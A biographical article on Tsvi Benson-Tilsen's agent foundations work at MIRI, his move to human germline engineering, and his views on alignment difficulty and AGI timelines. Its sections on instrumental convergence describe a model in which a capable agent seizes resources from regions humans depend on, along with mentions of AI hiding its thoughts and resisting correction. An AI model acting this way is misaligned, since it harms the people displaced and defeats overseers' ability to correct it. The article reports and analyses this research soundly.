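# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen: from agent foundations research at MIRI to the Berkeley Genomics Project

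## His mathematical training, route into AI alignment and career

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who worked for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, on the theory of how rational agents reason and decide. In late 2024 he co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to speed up human germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the DNA that a future child will have and can pass on. Both jobs stem from his worry that machines more capable than people could wipe out humanity. At MIRI he looked for theory that would help make such machines safe, but Mother Jones (2026) reported that he has since concluded that neither he nor anyone else is smart enough to find the answer. He wants humanity to put off building these machines and meanwhile raise people who are smart enough.

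Others at MIRI also lost hope in the technical work during these years, and the institute shifted to policy and public persuasion, while Benson-Tilsen turned to reproductive biology. He reached that decision through an argument whose steps readers can test one by one: agency needs a mathematical theory, today's researchers will not solve the alignment problem, smarter people might, and those people could grow up soon enough to matter.

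### MIRI and the alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of making a highly capable AI system pursue aims its makers would endorse. It is most pressing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Benson-Tilsen uses that term for a system that affects the world the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out. Such a system could come up with plans its makers had never considered and could not judge. "If it's smarter than you, you cannot tell what's dangerous necessarily," he told Mother Jones, adding that it could hide its thoughts.

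Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist, and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and assumed that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. After looking into it, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It took its present name in 2013.

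For some years in between, the institute put most of its effort into building a community. The community met mainly on LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion on how to reason better, where Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts on probability, evidence and the ways human thinking goes wrong. Its members are usually called rationalists. Their interest in good reasoning is connected to their worry about AI, because a theory of how an ideal reasoner weighs evidence and chooses actions would apply to machines as much as to people. Many alignment researchers, including Benson-Tilsen, still publish their arguments on LessWrong.

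From 2013 MIRI focused mainly on research, in particular agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical account of reasoning, goals and decisions in agents, including agents that reason about themselves. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, explained the approach in a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI, 2016). She said MIRI's researchers asked how they could achieve an outcome in principle if they had some great capability, such as unlimited computing power, whereas most AI researchers ask how to build a practical system that achieves it. Taylor described the ideal recruit as someone "able to think about thorny philosophical problems and break off parts of them" for mathematical treatment.

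Her example was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic has already settled but which the reasoner has not had time to work out, such as whether some enormous number is prime. Textbook probability theory is little help here because it assumes that the reasoner already sees every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real machine does.

### From Chicago to MIRI

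Benson-Tilsen came to these questions through mathematics, in which he earned a bachelor's degree with honours at the University of Chicago. He then entered the PhD programme of the Group in Logic and the Methodology of Science at the University of California, Berkeley. *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, a biographical note from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, describes him as on leave from that programme but gives no dates for the degree or the leave. Mother Jones refers to his doctoral candidacy in the past tense and doesn't mention a doctorate. It is unclear how he first heard of MIRI, but he wrote a technical report on decision theory for the institute in 2014, three years before it hired him.

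By 2016 he was a regular collaborator. An online index of computer scientists, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, lists four of his papers, three from 2016 and one from 2017. He wrote one with Nate Soares, on the intermediate goals that would serve an agent whatever its final aim. The other three concern logical uncertainty. "Logical Induction", the best known of these, describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements. The 2017 conference paper on the same problem was written by Scott Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor, according to *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* in the computer science bibliography dblp.

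Garrabrant was the primary author of "Logical Induction". He had a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, and joined MIRI in 2015. A colleague recalled in the MIRI question session that he thought of the central idea on his walk to work. Soares, a former software engineer at Google, had joined in 2014 and was the primary author of most of MIRI's agent foundations agenda, according to the institute's *Our Team*. Critch and Taylor also joined in 2015, and by the autumn of 2016 Taylor was leading a second research programme, on alignment in machine learning systems. Benson-Tilsen was the only one of the five authors not yet on the staff. In a forum comment under the name TsviBT, he recalled that the group refined the paper's notation, proof techniques and theorem statements over several rounds of rewriting.

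MIRI was optimistic that autumn. A year earlier, Soares had said he would be thrilled by serious progress within five years on any of five big open problems: reasoning well under logical uncertainty, identifying the best available decision, learning about an environment from inside it, working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world, and reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners. He now counted logical induction as serious progress on two of them, perhaps three. The institute hoped to double its research team within a year or two. But in the same MIRI session, a staff member acknowledged that research advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, did not think work on logical uncertainty or decision theory was likely to matter for safety.

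Benson-Tilsen also joined the session, and his answers are the best first-hand evidence of why he chose MIRI. One was about "proving the friendliness" of an AI, a phrase outsiders often associated with the institute. He replied that the researchers did not generally think in those terms, because the main difficulty was design. Nobody yet knew which properties a safe system should have, and proofs would be of limited use until somebody did. He expected that formally specifying those properties would get researchers most of the way to a design.

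Another participant asked what would make him give up on MIRI. He credited the institute with research that universities and companies would not do on their own, some influence over them, and strategic knowledge about reducing the risk. He thought the research and the strategic knowledge were its strengths. He would give up on MIRI if the research turned out weak and the influence did not grow. He would see the institute as much less crucial if academia and industry took over all the important safety research. He would probably do something different if outsiders proved too hard to steer, the research moved too slowly and he expected "game-changing AI" soon. He did not mention the possibility that the problem might be too hard for anyone now working on it, which he eventually concluded. In 2016 he was asking whether MIRI was the right place to work on alignment, and he assumed that people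 like himself could make progress.

### Seven years on the staff

He joined full time in June 2017. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced him as one of four new full-time researchers, with Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Marcello Herreshoff. It also reported that Taylor, one of Benson-Tilsen's co-authors, and Patrick LaVictoire had left. His exact job title is unclear. When MIRI (2017) hired Eisenstat and Herreshoff that March, it called them "research fellows", a term it used for permanent, full-time posts. It called Benson-Tilsen a "full-time researcher" and later listed him under "Research Staff", so "researcher" is the safest description.

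MIRI lists his subjects as logical uncertainty, logical counterfactuals and reflectively stable decision making. A logical counterfactual is a question about what would follow if some mathematical falsehood were true. An agent faces such questions when it considers an action that its own program logically will not produce. A way of making decisions is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it and is free to rewrite itself would choose to keep it.

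His output in those years is harder to establish because the index of his papers stops in 2017, the year he was hired. Such indexes leave out blog posts, and he wrote many, but MIRI's secrecy may also help explain the gap. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) described a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about the highly secretive work at MIRI. Demski recalled that there was always an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, though it was never clear to him what. He also thought secrecy had slowed the research by cutting it off from feedback. Demski does not write about Benson-Tilsen, but the two worked in the same small group.

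That group was also no longer central to MIRI. In 2017 the institute moved its main effort to new alignment projects that needed much more engineering, while agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. By the end of 2020 Soares judged that the new projects had largely failed. The leadership spent two years looking for a better plan. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen, it decided to pursue an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and put policy and communications ahead of research.

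### The end of the agent foundations team

The team ended soon after the change. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that "Scott Garrabrant and others" would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. As AI capabilities advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become more pessimistic about this kind of work yielding significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or turning it into a separate group whose money MIRI would handle, but decided against both. Demski wrote in August that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that the process of deciding its fate had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

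The decision puzzled some of the institute's supporters. One reader, commenting on the copy of the newsletter that MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong, pointed out that pausing AI is useful because it gives researchers more time, and asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would stop funding research that could use that time. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He still thought it was good that the field existed. Several of the former members later sought funding through a new umbrella organisation and received relatively little.

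The objection is strong, and the leadership's wider views only partly answer it. By then, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human cognition first and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted. Benson-Tilsen now holds a similar position, though his favoured example is genetics and theirs was uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer.

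The timing suggests that his departure was connected to the team's closure, since seven years from June 2017 end in June 2024. He also worked on the same subjects as the people who left. But MIRI named only Garrabrant, Demski's post does not mention Benson-Tilsen, and Mother Jones reports his loss of confidence without dating his departure or mentioning the closure. None of these sources states why he left.

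His interest in genetics began before the team at MIRI closed. In a spring 2025 funding appeal on Manifund, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he wrote that he had spent the past three years studying the field, by reading, writing, meeting people in it and raising money for others. He therefore started in about 2022, while he was still at MIRI, so the team's closing cannot have given him the idea of changing careers, though it may have determined when he did so.

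Mother Jones writes that Benson-Tilsen "founded" the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024, but "co-founder" is more accurate, since his own appeal refers to "me and my cofounder Rachel Reid". Reid concentrated on running events. The project has no connection with the university where he had studied. He built its website in 2025 and at first lived on his savings. He told donors, "I don't have a track record on similar projects."

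In March 2025, Benson-Tilsen published *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025), a book-length survey of the technical routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce threats to humanity's survival, later appointed him as one of the recommenders for a 2026 round. Recommenders assess applications and jointly propose who should receive money, but they do not make the final decision. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification*, he described the projects he hoped to see.

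## His research at MIRI on logical uncertainty and rational agents

Benson-Tilsen's research at MIRI rested on the belief that nobody can make a powerful agent safe without a theory of how it reasons. The argument is that a machine more capable than its makers will meet situations they never imagined, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. To be confident in it, they would need to know why its way of reasoning leads to good decisions. Standard theories of rationality are little help, because they don't account for a real machine having limited time to think, being part of the world it has to understand, and perhaps being able to rewrite itself.

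In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues accepted that any practical system would rely on heuristics and approximations. They argued that scientists could still build reliable systems more easily if they could relate those approximations to an ideal algorithm proven to behave well.

The weak point is the link between the ideal and the practical system. A 2016 review of MIRI papers for Open Philanthropy described MIRI as believing, roughly, that robust reasoning would resemble logical reasoning so closely that obstacles to proof would also be obstacles for practical systems. If that belief is wrong, the theory could be correct but useless to engineers.

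### Why probability theory is not enough

Probability theory works well for an unseen coin toss, but not for logical uncertainty, which thinking alone can remove. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any other truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if the digit is a 7, a reasoner who obeys those laws must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing it. Earlier writers proposed enforcing this law only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. That doesn't settle what the reasoner should believe before finding that proof, when a probability would be most useful.

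The traditional defence of the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that will lose them money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know can do the same, so only someone who knows all of logic is safe. The five authors weakened the standard, asking only that no efficient betting strategy be able to take unlimited money from the reasoner.

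### Beliefs as market prices

In their setup, every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, so if it gives a sentence a probability of 50% on some day, it must buy or sell shares in that sentence for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction produces proofs, and the reasoner tries to set good prices before they arrive. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compares this process to a community of mathematicians and programmers.

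A trader is a program that bets against these prices. Each day it produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at given prices. The program must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The rule must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices causes only a tiny change in the trade.

To define exploitation, the authors value the trader's cash and shares in every plausible world. A plausible world is a way of labelling all sentences true or false that simple Boolean logic cannot yet rule out, given the theorems proved by that day. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i, the trader's net worth on day n in world W is

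W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every world that is plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Its possible losses then never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof arrives, the trader could lose everything it has spent. Afterwards, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day and exploits the market. The limit on losses means that a trader does not exploit the market if it buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100, then 1,000, and so on. It profits every round, but the amount it risks grows without limit.

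Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose deduction has shown that at least one of two sentences holds, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1 in every remaining world.

The digits of pi show how this forces sensible beliefs about things nobody has computed. For each n, take the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that the reasoner cannot compute the digit in time. Assume also that the digits look random to every efficient method, so that whichever claims the method picks out, a tenth of them are true in the long run.

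Now suppose the price of the nth claim on day n kept returning to 8 cents. A trader could buy whenever this happened. Because the trader is an efficient method, a tenth of its shares would pay out, and it would make an average of 2 cents on each. It could limit its losses by never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled claims, and waiting for deduction to settle old ones before buying more. Its gains would then grow without limit. If the price kept returning to 12 cents, another trader could profit by selling. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, its prices for these claims must approach 10 cents. When deduction reaches a digit, the price of that claim moves to $1 or to zero.

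Benson-Tilsen, Garrabrant and five others had already tried to formalise this requirement in isolation in another 2016 paper. In "Logical Induction" it follows from the ban on exploitation.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

"Logical Induction" also proves that logical inductors exist, by giving an algorithm that computes one. The algorithm must set prices that defeat infinitely many traders, and does so by merging them into one.

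The algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any trade that could lose a copy more than its budget in some plausible world. It multiplies the trades of trader number k with budget b by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ and adds the results to form one combined trader. These weights shrink fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it makes a fixed fraction of the same bets.

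The remaining task is to find prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. The proof uses a procedure that raises the price of every sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, while keeping all prices between zero and $1. The procedure is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the trader's gain on day n below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and therefore its total gain below $1.

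The argument fails without continuity. For example, a sentence could state that its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more, no price would balance the market. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these: a program can compute its probabilities, and efficient bettors cannot exploit them. They then proved that ten more follow. Since they did not build in those ten, this is the best evidence that their criterion captures part of good reasoning.

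One of these results is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem approaches 1, the price of every refutable sentence approaches 0, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up correctly. The prices are also calibrated, so about 80% of the claims priced near 80% turn out to be true, provided that this proportion converges.

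The results on self-trust matter most for agents that reason about themselves. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Logical inductors come close to this kind of trust by using probabilities. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a claim a probability of more than 95%, it gives that claim at least 95% now. The self-trust theorem avoids the paradoxes that sentences about the inductor's own future probabilities could produce by giving the inductor only limited precision about what those probabilities will be.

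All these guarantees concern the long run. "Logical Induction" proves that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a date by which its price will be close to $1. Such a function would let a program decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible. A logical inductor may therefore be badly wrong about any particular claim on any particular day. This is a serious gap for safety, because a powerful machine might have only one chance to get a dangerous decision right.

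The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and its authors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compared it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out, but whose basic idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They hoped logical induction would inspire practical methods in the same way, but left that for others to test.

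The paper does not list what each of its five authors contributed, so it is unclear which parts were Benson-Tilsen's. The abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania calls the criterion "Garrabrant induction", which fits Garrabrant's role as primary author.

### From belief to choice

Logical induction is a theory of belief and does not specify how an agent should act. It also cannot direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. Two years earlier, in *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen had studied simple agents that use a form of updateless decision theory. Researchers developed this theory for problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, and does not reconsider it after each observation.

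These agents decide by searching for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I will get that payoff". But in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and finds a proof that taking the $10 would earn it nothing. It then takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the statement is true, but useless for deciding what to do. Researchers call this a spurious counterfactual.

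One remedy is "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. If its logic is consistent, no such proof can then exist, so the spurious reasoning cannot start. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Benson-Tilsen gave an algorithm that predicts how these agents behave when they search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. It follows that playing chicken is the only way for such agents to guarantee the best result.

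The wider problem is logical counterfactuals, which arise whenever a deterministic program considers an action it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein argued that decision theory needs an account of them, and discussed attempts to provide one using graphical models and proof search. Logical induction offered some hope, because its prices must allow for a false statement until deduction rules it out, and may be sensible until then. But the statement's price eventually falls to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee reasonable answers about what would follow from it.

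In seminar slides titled *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016) described MIRI's focus as using logical inductors to ask new questions about alignment, but the first follow-up work was mostly about the inductors themselves. A month after the logical induction paper appeared, MIRI (2016) listed four new posts, including a proof that the set of logical inductors is not convex.

Even people close to this research still disagree about the theory of choice. In *Coherent Care*, a much later LessWrong post, Demski looks for his next "tiling" theorem, a result about when an agent would approve of successors that reason as it does. He also describes friends who are still not convinced of updateless decision theory. It is unclear how much Benson-Tilsen worked out on these questions between 2017 and 2024 without publishing it.

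### Why a capable agent would take resources

Benson-Tilsen also studied what a powerful agent would do if it reasoned perfectly. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to test it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) names Benson-Tilsen as the writer, with contributions from Soares. The two credit Benya Fallenstein with the model's core idea.

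The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it assigns there determine which actions are possible. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the strategy that gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible final states equally.

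The proofs rely on a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra. The paper's example is building solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than was used to make them. If a cheap lunch is available in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and the agent can spare the resources to start it, then at least one of the agent's best strategies takes resources from that region. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy takes resources from the region. The same holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose from changes to the region.

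A toy example shows that an agent caring about a region is not enough to protect it. Each region is a row of cells, marked 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent can burn a cell to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all but at most one of the cells there. If it values the region, it burns cells or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 is left. Either way, people who lived there and wanted some other pattern would lose that pattern.

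Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer people who expected powerful machines to leave humanity alone. Some had argued that the machines would find plenty of resources elsewhere. In the model this makes no difference unless taking resources from the human region uses up more than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought this implausible, noting that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Others had argued that machines would prefer to trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agreed that the agent would trade with people for as long as this gained it more than force would, but they thought it reasonable to expect this only while the machine was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

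The theorems follow largely from the model's assumptions. In the model, extra resources can never hurt, so an agent that always finds the best strategy will take them whenever they help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that the theorems were not mathematically difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. Their agent is in effect all-knowing. They expected a sufficiently powerful approximation of it to behave the same way if it could work out how, but the model does not show when a real, limited system would start to do so.

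The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's death or an increase in its intelligence only crudely. The paper's conclusion mentions incentives for both self-preservation and gathering resources, but the theorems cover only gathering resources.

Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, groups the paper with similar later results and asks how far they bear on whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. This paper's theorems do not bear on that question very far, because they leave open whether anyone will build an agent like the one in the model. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, challenges a different part of Omohundro's argument by arguing that an agent can rationally pursue its goals without trying to preserve them. This weakens the broader thesis that Benson-Tilsen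 and Soares set out to support, but it does not affect their theorems about resources, because they gave their agent fixed goals.

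## His essays on why alignment is hard and when AGI will come

In 2023, while still at MIRI, Benson-Tilsen published essays on his blog and on LessWrong arguing that nobody has a good reason to expect any current idea to produce an aligned AGI, and that AGI is probably decades away. Many people who share his fear of AGI expect it within about ten years. The case for his later work depends on both opinions, because smarter people would be unnecessary if alignment were easy and would come too late if AGI were imminent.

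### Why he thinks current ideas are not enough

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he wrote that no one has good reason to think current ideas would give an aligned or corrigible AGI. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off. He also made the much stronger claim that if AGI comes, everyone dies. This claim is stronger because a method that nobody has reason to trust might still work. It depends on the further premise that a misaligned AGI would almost certainly be lethal. His earlier model of resource-seeking agents supports that premise, but only for an agent that always finds the best strategy.

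He gave his reasons for the weaker claim in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants to make an aligned AGI has to design deep structures of its mind and clear up confusions about minds in general. Both tasks require suitable concepts, and the existing ones are not good enough for thinking clearly about minds, so researchers have to change them and invent new ones.

These concepts are hard to define because they depend on one another. A corrigible machine helps people fix its flaws, so a researcher who wants to define corrigibility exactly has to say what counts as a flaw in a mind. That depends on what the machine is trying to do, and therefore on what trying is, and also on which parts of the machine make up the agent that does the trying. Each of these ideas is as unclear as corrigibility, and a researcher who stops to clarify one soon has several more to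 clarify.

He proposes working on the whole set together. For each concept, researchers would collect examples, intuitions, formal definitions and contradictions, so that even an unfinished concept could help them work on related ones. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, in which a reader understands each passage of a text through the whole and the whole through its passages. Benson-Tilsen called the method "the obvious thing to try" but did not promise that it would work.

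In 2016 he thought the main difficulty was working out which properties a safe system should have. By 2023 he thought researchers lacked even the concepts to state those properties. If he is right, no test could show that a current method produces them. One reader commented that *A hermeneutic net for agency* covered too much. The reader granted that re-examining physics, information theory and learning theory might conceivably solve alignment, but considered those theories mature and preferred to concentrate on intelligence, agency and ethics.

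A more damaging doubt is whether anyone needs to design the deep structure of a mind at all. AI companies mostly train a network and keep adjusting it until it behaves well. If that is enough, they can succeed without a theory of agency. Some people inside agent foundations also have doubts. *We are confused about agency* was written by someone deeply engaged in the field who is unsure whether the title is true. The post describes the title as a phrase that signals membership of MIRI's research culture. Even if the phrase is true, it shows only that the theory is unfinished, not that engineers need it.

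Benson-Tilsen's best explanation of why alignment is hard is a 2024 note on reflective stability in *TsviBT's Shortform*, his collection of brief posts on LessWrong. He complained that alignment researchers think reflective stability is about guarantees or ideal rationality. He argues that a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge. Gaining that knowledge involves deep change in the mind, which means that strong goal-seeking forces are at work on every part of it. A habit learned in training, such as not harming people, will then last only if something preserves it, so good behaviour before the change is poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

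He was blunter in Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), a podcast interview with Liron Shapira. He argued that people should stop developing AGI and stigmatise the work as they do gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. One chapter of the interview is titled "The State of AI Alignment Research: 0% Progress". This figure can be true only of progress towards a method that would work on a superhuman machine, since developers have learnt to make their present models better behaved.

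Some researchers think this progress is nearly enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

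*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies directly to MIRI's version of the argument and draws on earlier writing by Paul Christiano, Joe Carlsmith and others. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that one is more than 98% likely. MIRI's argument starts from the premise that nobody can predict what AI systems will do once they are far more capable. The best answer is that developers need not reach that level in one step. They could stop at a system about as capable as a good human researcher, which they can still check fairly well, and have it work on aligning its successor.

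This plan depends on a machine doing original research before its mind starts to change in the way Benson-Tilsen describes. His note implies that original thought and deep change always come together, though nobody has shown this. If they do, the helper would already be dangerous by the time it could do the research.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a position between these. It compares possible levels of difficulty to the Apollo programme and to P versus NP, the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science. It concludes that alignment could easily be as hard as Apollo, that little evidence rules this out, and that the P versus NP level is less likely. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers lack the equivalent of the physics that the Apollo engineers already knew.

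### Why he expects AGI to take decades

He also bases his view of AGI timelines on ideas he thinks are missing. On what he calls the conceptual view, people will first make AGI "by combining some set of significant ideas about intelligence". His examples include search, probability distributions and gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which neural networks learn. Such ideas come largely from a few great thinkers, and often one has to come before the next. The conceptual view allows that humanity may already have all the ideas it needs. Benson-Tilsen thinks it doesn't, but he is less sure of this than of the view itself.

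In 2023 he gave a 3 to 10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% over the following 45 years, with a median of about 2075. He called these "butt-numbers" and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take. He was reluctant to give figures because people copy one another's estimates, and because a single probability mixes things he had thought about with things he hadn't, such as how many people will be doing original research in 15 years.

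In a later exchange with a reader, he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at roughly 20%, and in April 2026 his estimate was reported as around 20% by 2050. Spreading the 40 to 45% in his 2023 forecast evenly over its 45 years gives about 14 to 27% by 2050, so his estimate had hardly changed after three years of rapid progress in AI.

In most of the 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen replies to people who expect AGI sooner than he does. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI's long-run effects, had argued that developers were increasing the computing power used for AI several times faster than in most of the field's history. If AGI needs some unknown amount of computing power, developers are unusually likely to reach that amount during a period of such fast growth. Benson-Tilsen accepted this logic, provided that every necessary input is growing. He thought the scarcest input was original thought about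 intelligence, which was growing slowly. He argued that many of the new researchers were applying and varying existing ideas, and that adding people barely speeds up discoveries that have to come in sequence.

Shulman also argued that with enough computing power, people could eventually rerun something like evolution until it produced intelligence. Benson-Tilsen broadly agreed but expected early attempts to stall. A simulation detailed enough to work would need far more computing power, and shortcuts that reduce the amount needed might remove whatever led real evolution to produce so much novelty.

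When others told him that AGI could come at any time because the old obstacles had gone, Benson-Tilsen answered that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing prevents it; somebody has to work out how to make it hold. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, countered that animal breeders succeed without understanding what happens inside the animals. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders start from creatures in which evolution has already built working solutions, whereas AI developers have no comparable stock of minds to select from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if they could mutate and recombine digital copies of human brains.

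A related argument is that only one more ingredient is missing, such as memory or self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself. He thought people who said this confused a weak example of an idea with its strongest form. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned through self-play, but children's self-play is far richer than a board game against a copy of oneself. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that exploit more computing power beat hand-coded human knowledge. He made a similar point about this lesson, which was that somebody still has to invent the general methods.

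Language models were the hardest case for his view, and he admitted that they should shorten people's timelines somewhat. But he thought their concepts were fixed and partial, came mostly from the data, and would not grow to fit new situations as a person's do. When a person says the right things about a branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the speaker has a feel for the objects involved. He argued that this inference fails for language models, because developers train them hardest on tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by examples. He also thought people had rightly concluded from the models' success that the models were surprisingly general, but had missed that the tasks needed less general intelligence than anyone had supposed.

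### The argument with Demski

In July 2025, Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, his former colleague at MIRI, published a long written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski began by giving a 50 to 60% chance that a dangerous, self-improving AI would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen questioned how anyone could be so confident. He gave less than a 4% chance that the kind of work the leading companies were doing would lead to AGI by then, and in the comments he put his overall figure at about 0.5 to 1%.

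Demski pointed to the companies' record of changing methods when the old ones reached their limits. Models that only imitate human text cannot go far beyond it. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human judgements of which answers were better, and in 2024 it added training that rewards chains of reasoning for reaching answers a computer can check. Each change increased what the models could achieve. Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Their models matched GPT-2, a system from 2019, and he thought a better-funded effort might do much more. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed by a model that still did so much worse than current ones.

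Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water had been an inch deep and was now several feet deep, so it was reasonable to fear an overflow. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water had risen because someone had opened another dam upstream, the store of human writing, and that this dam was now fully open, so the recent rise was a poor guide to the next one. Demski answered that the first flood might burst a second dam. He argued that even an AI with no creativity of its own could find every published idea about intelligence, combine them and write the code. Research that now takes generations of graduate students 30 years might then take weeks.

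This is the strongest objection in the debate, because it could be right even if AGI needs more ideas, as long as those ideas can come quickly. Benson-Tilsen agreed that such help would speed up research, but doubted that it would more than double the pace of the research that matters. He said that most people never have an idea of the required kind, and that more spare time would not change that. Demski nevertheless ended at about 30%. He expected only one or two more changes of method before AI could contribute substantially to research, or before the money for larger training runs ran out around 2028, and he was no longer sure those changes would be enough.

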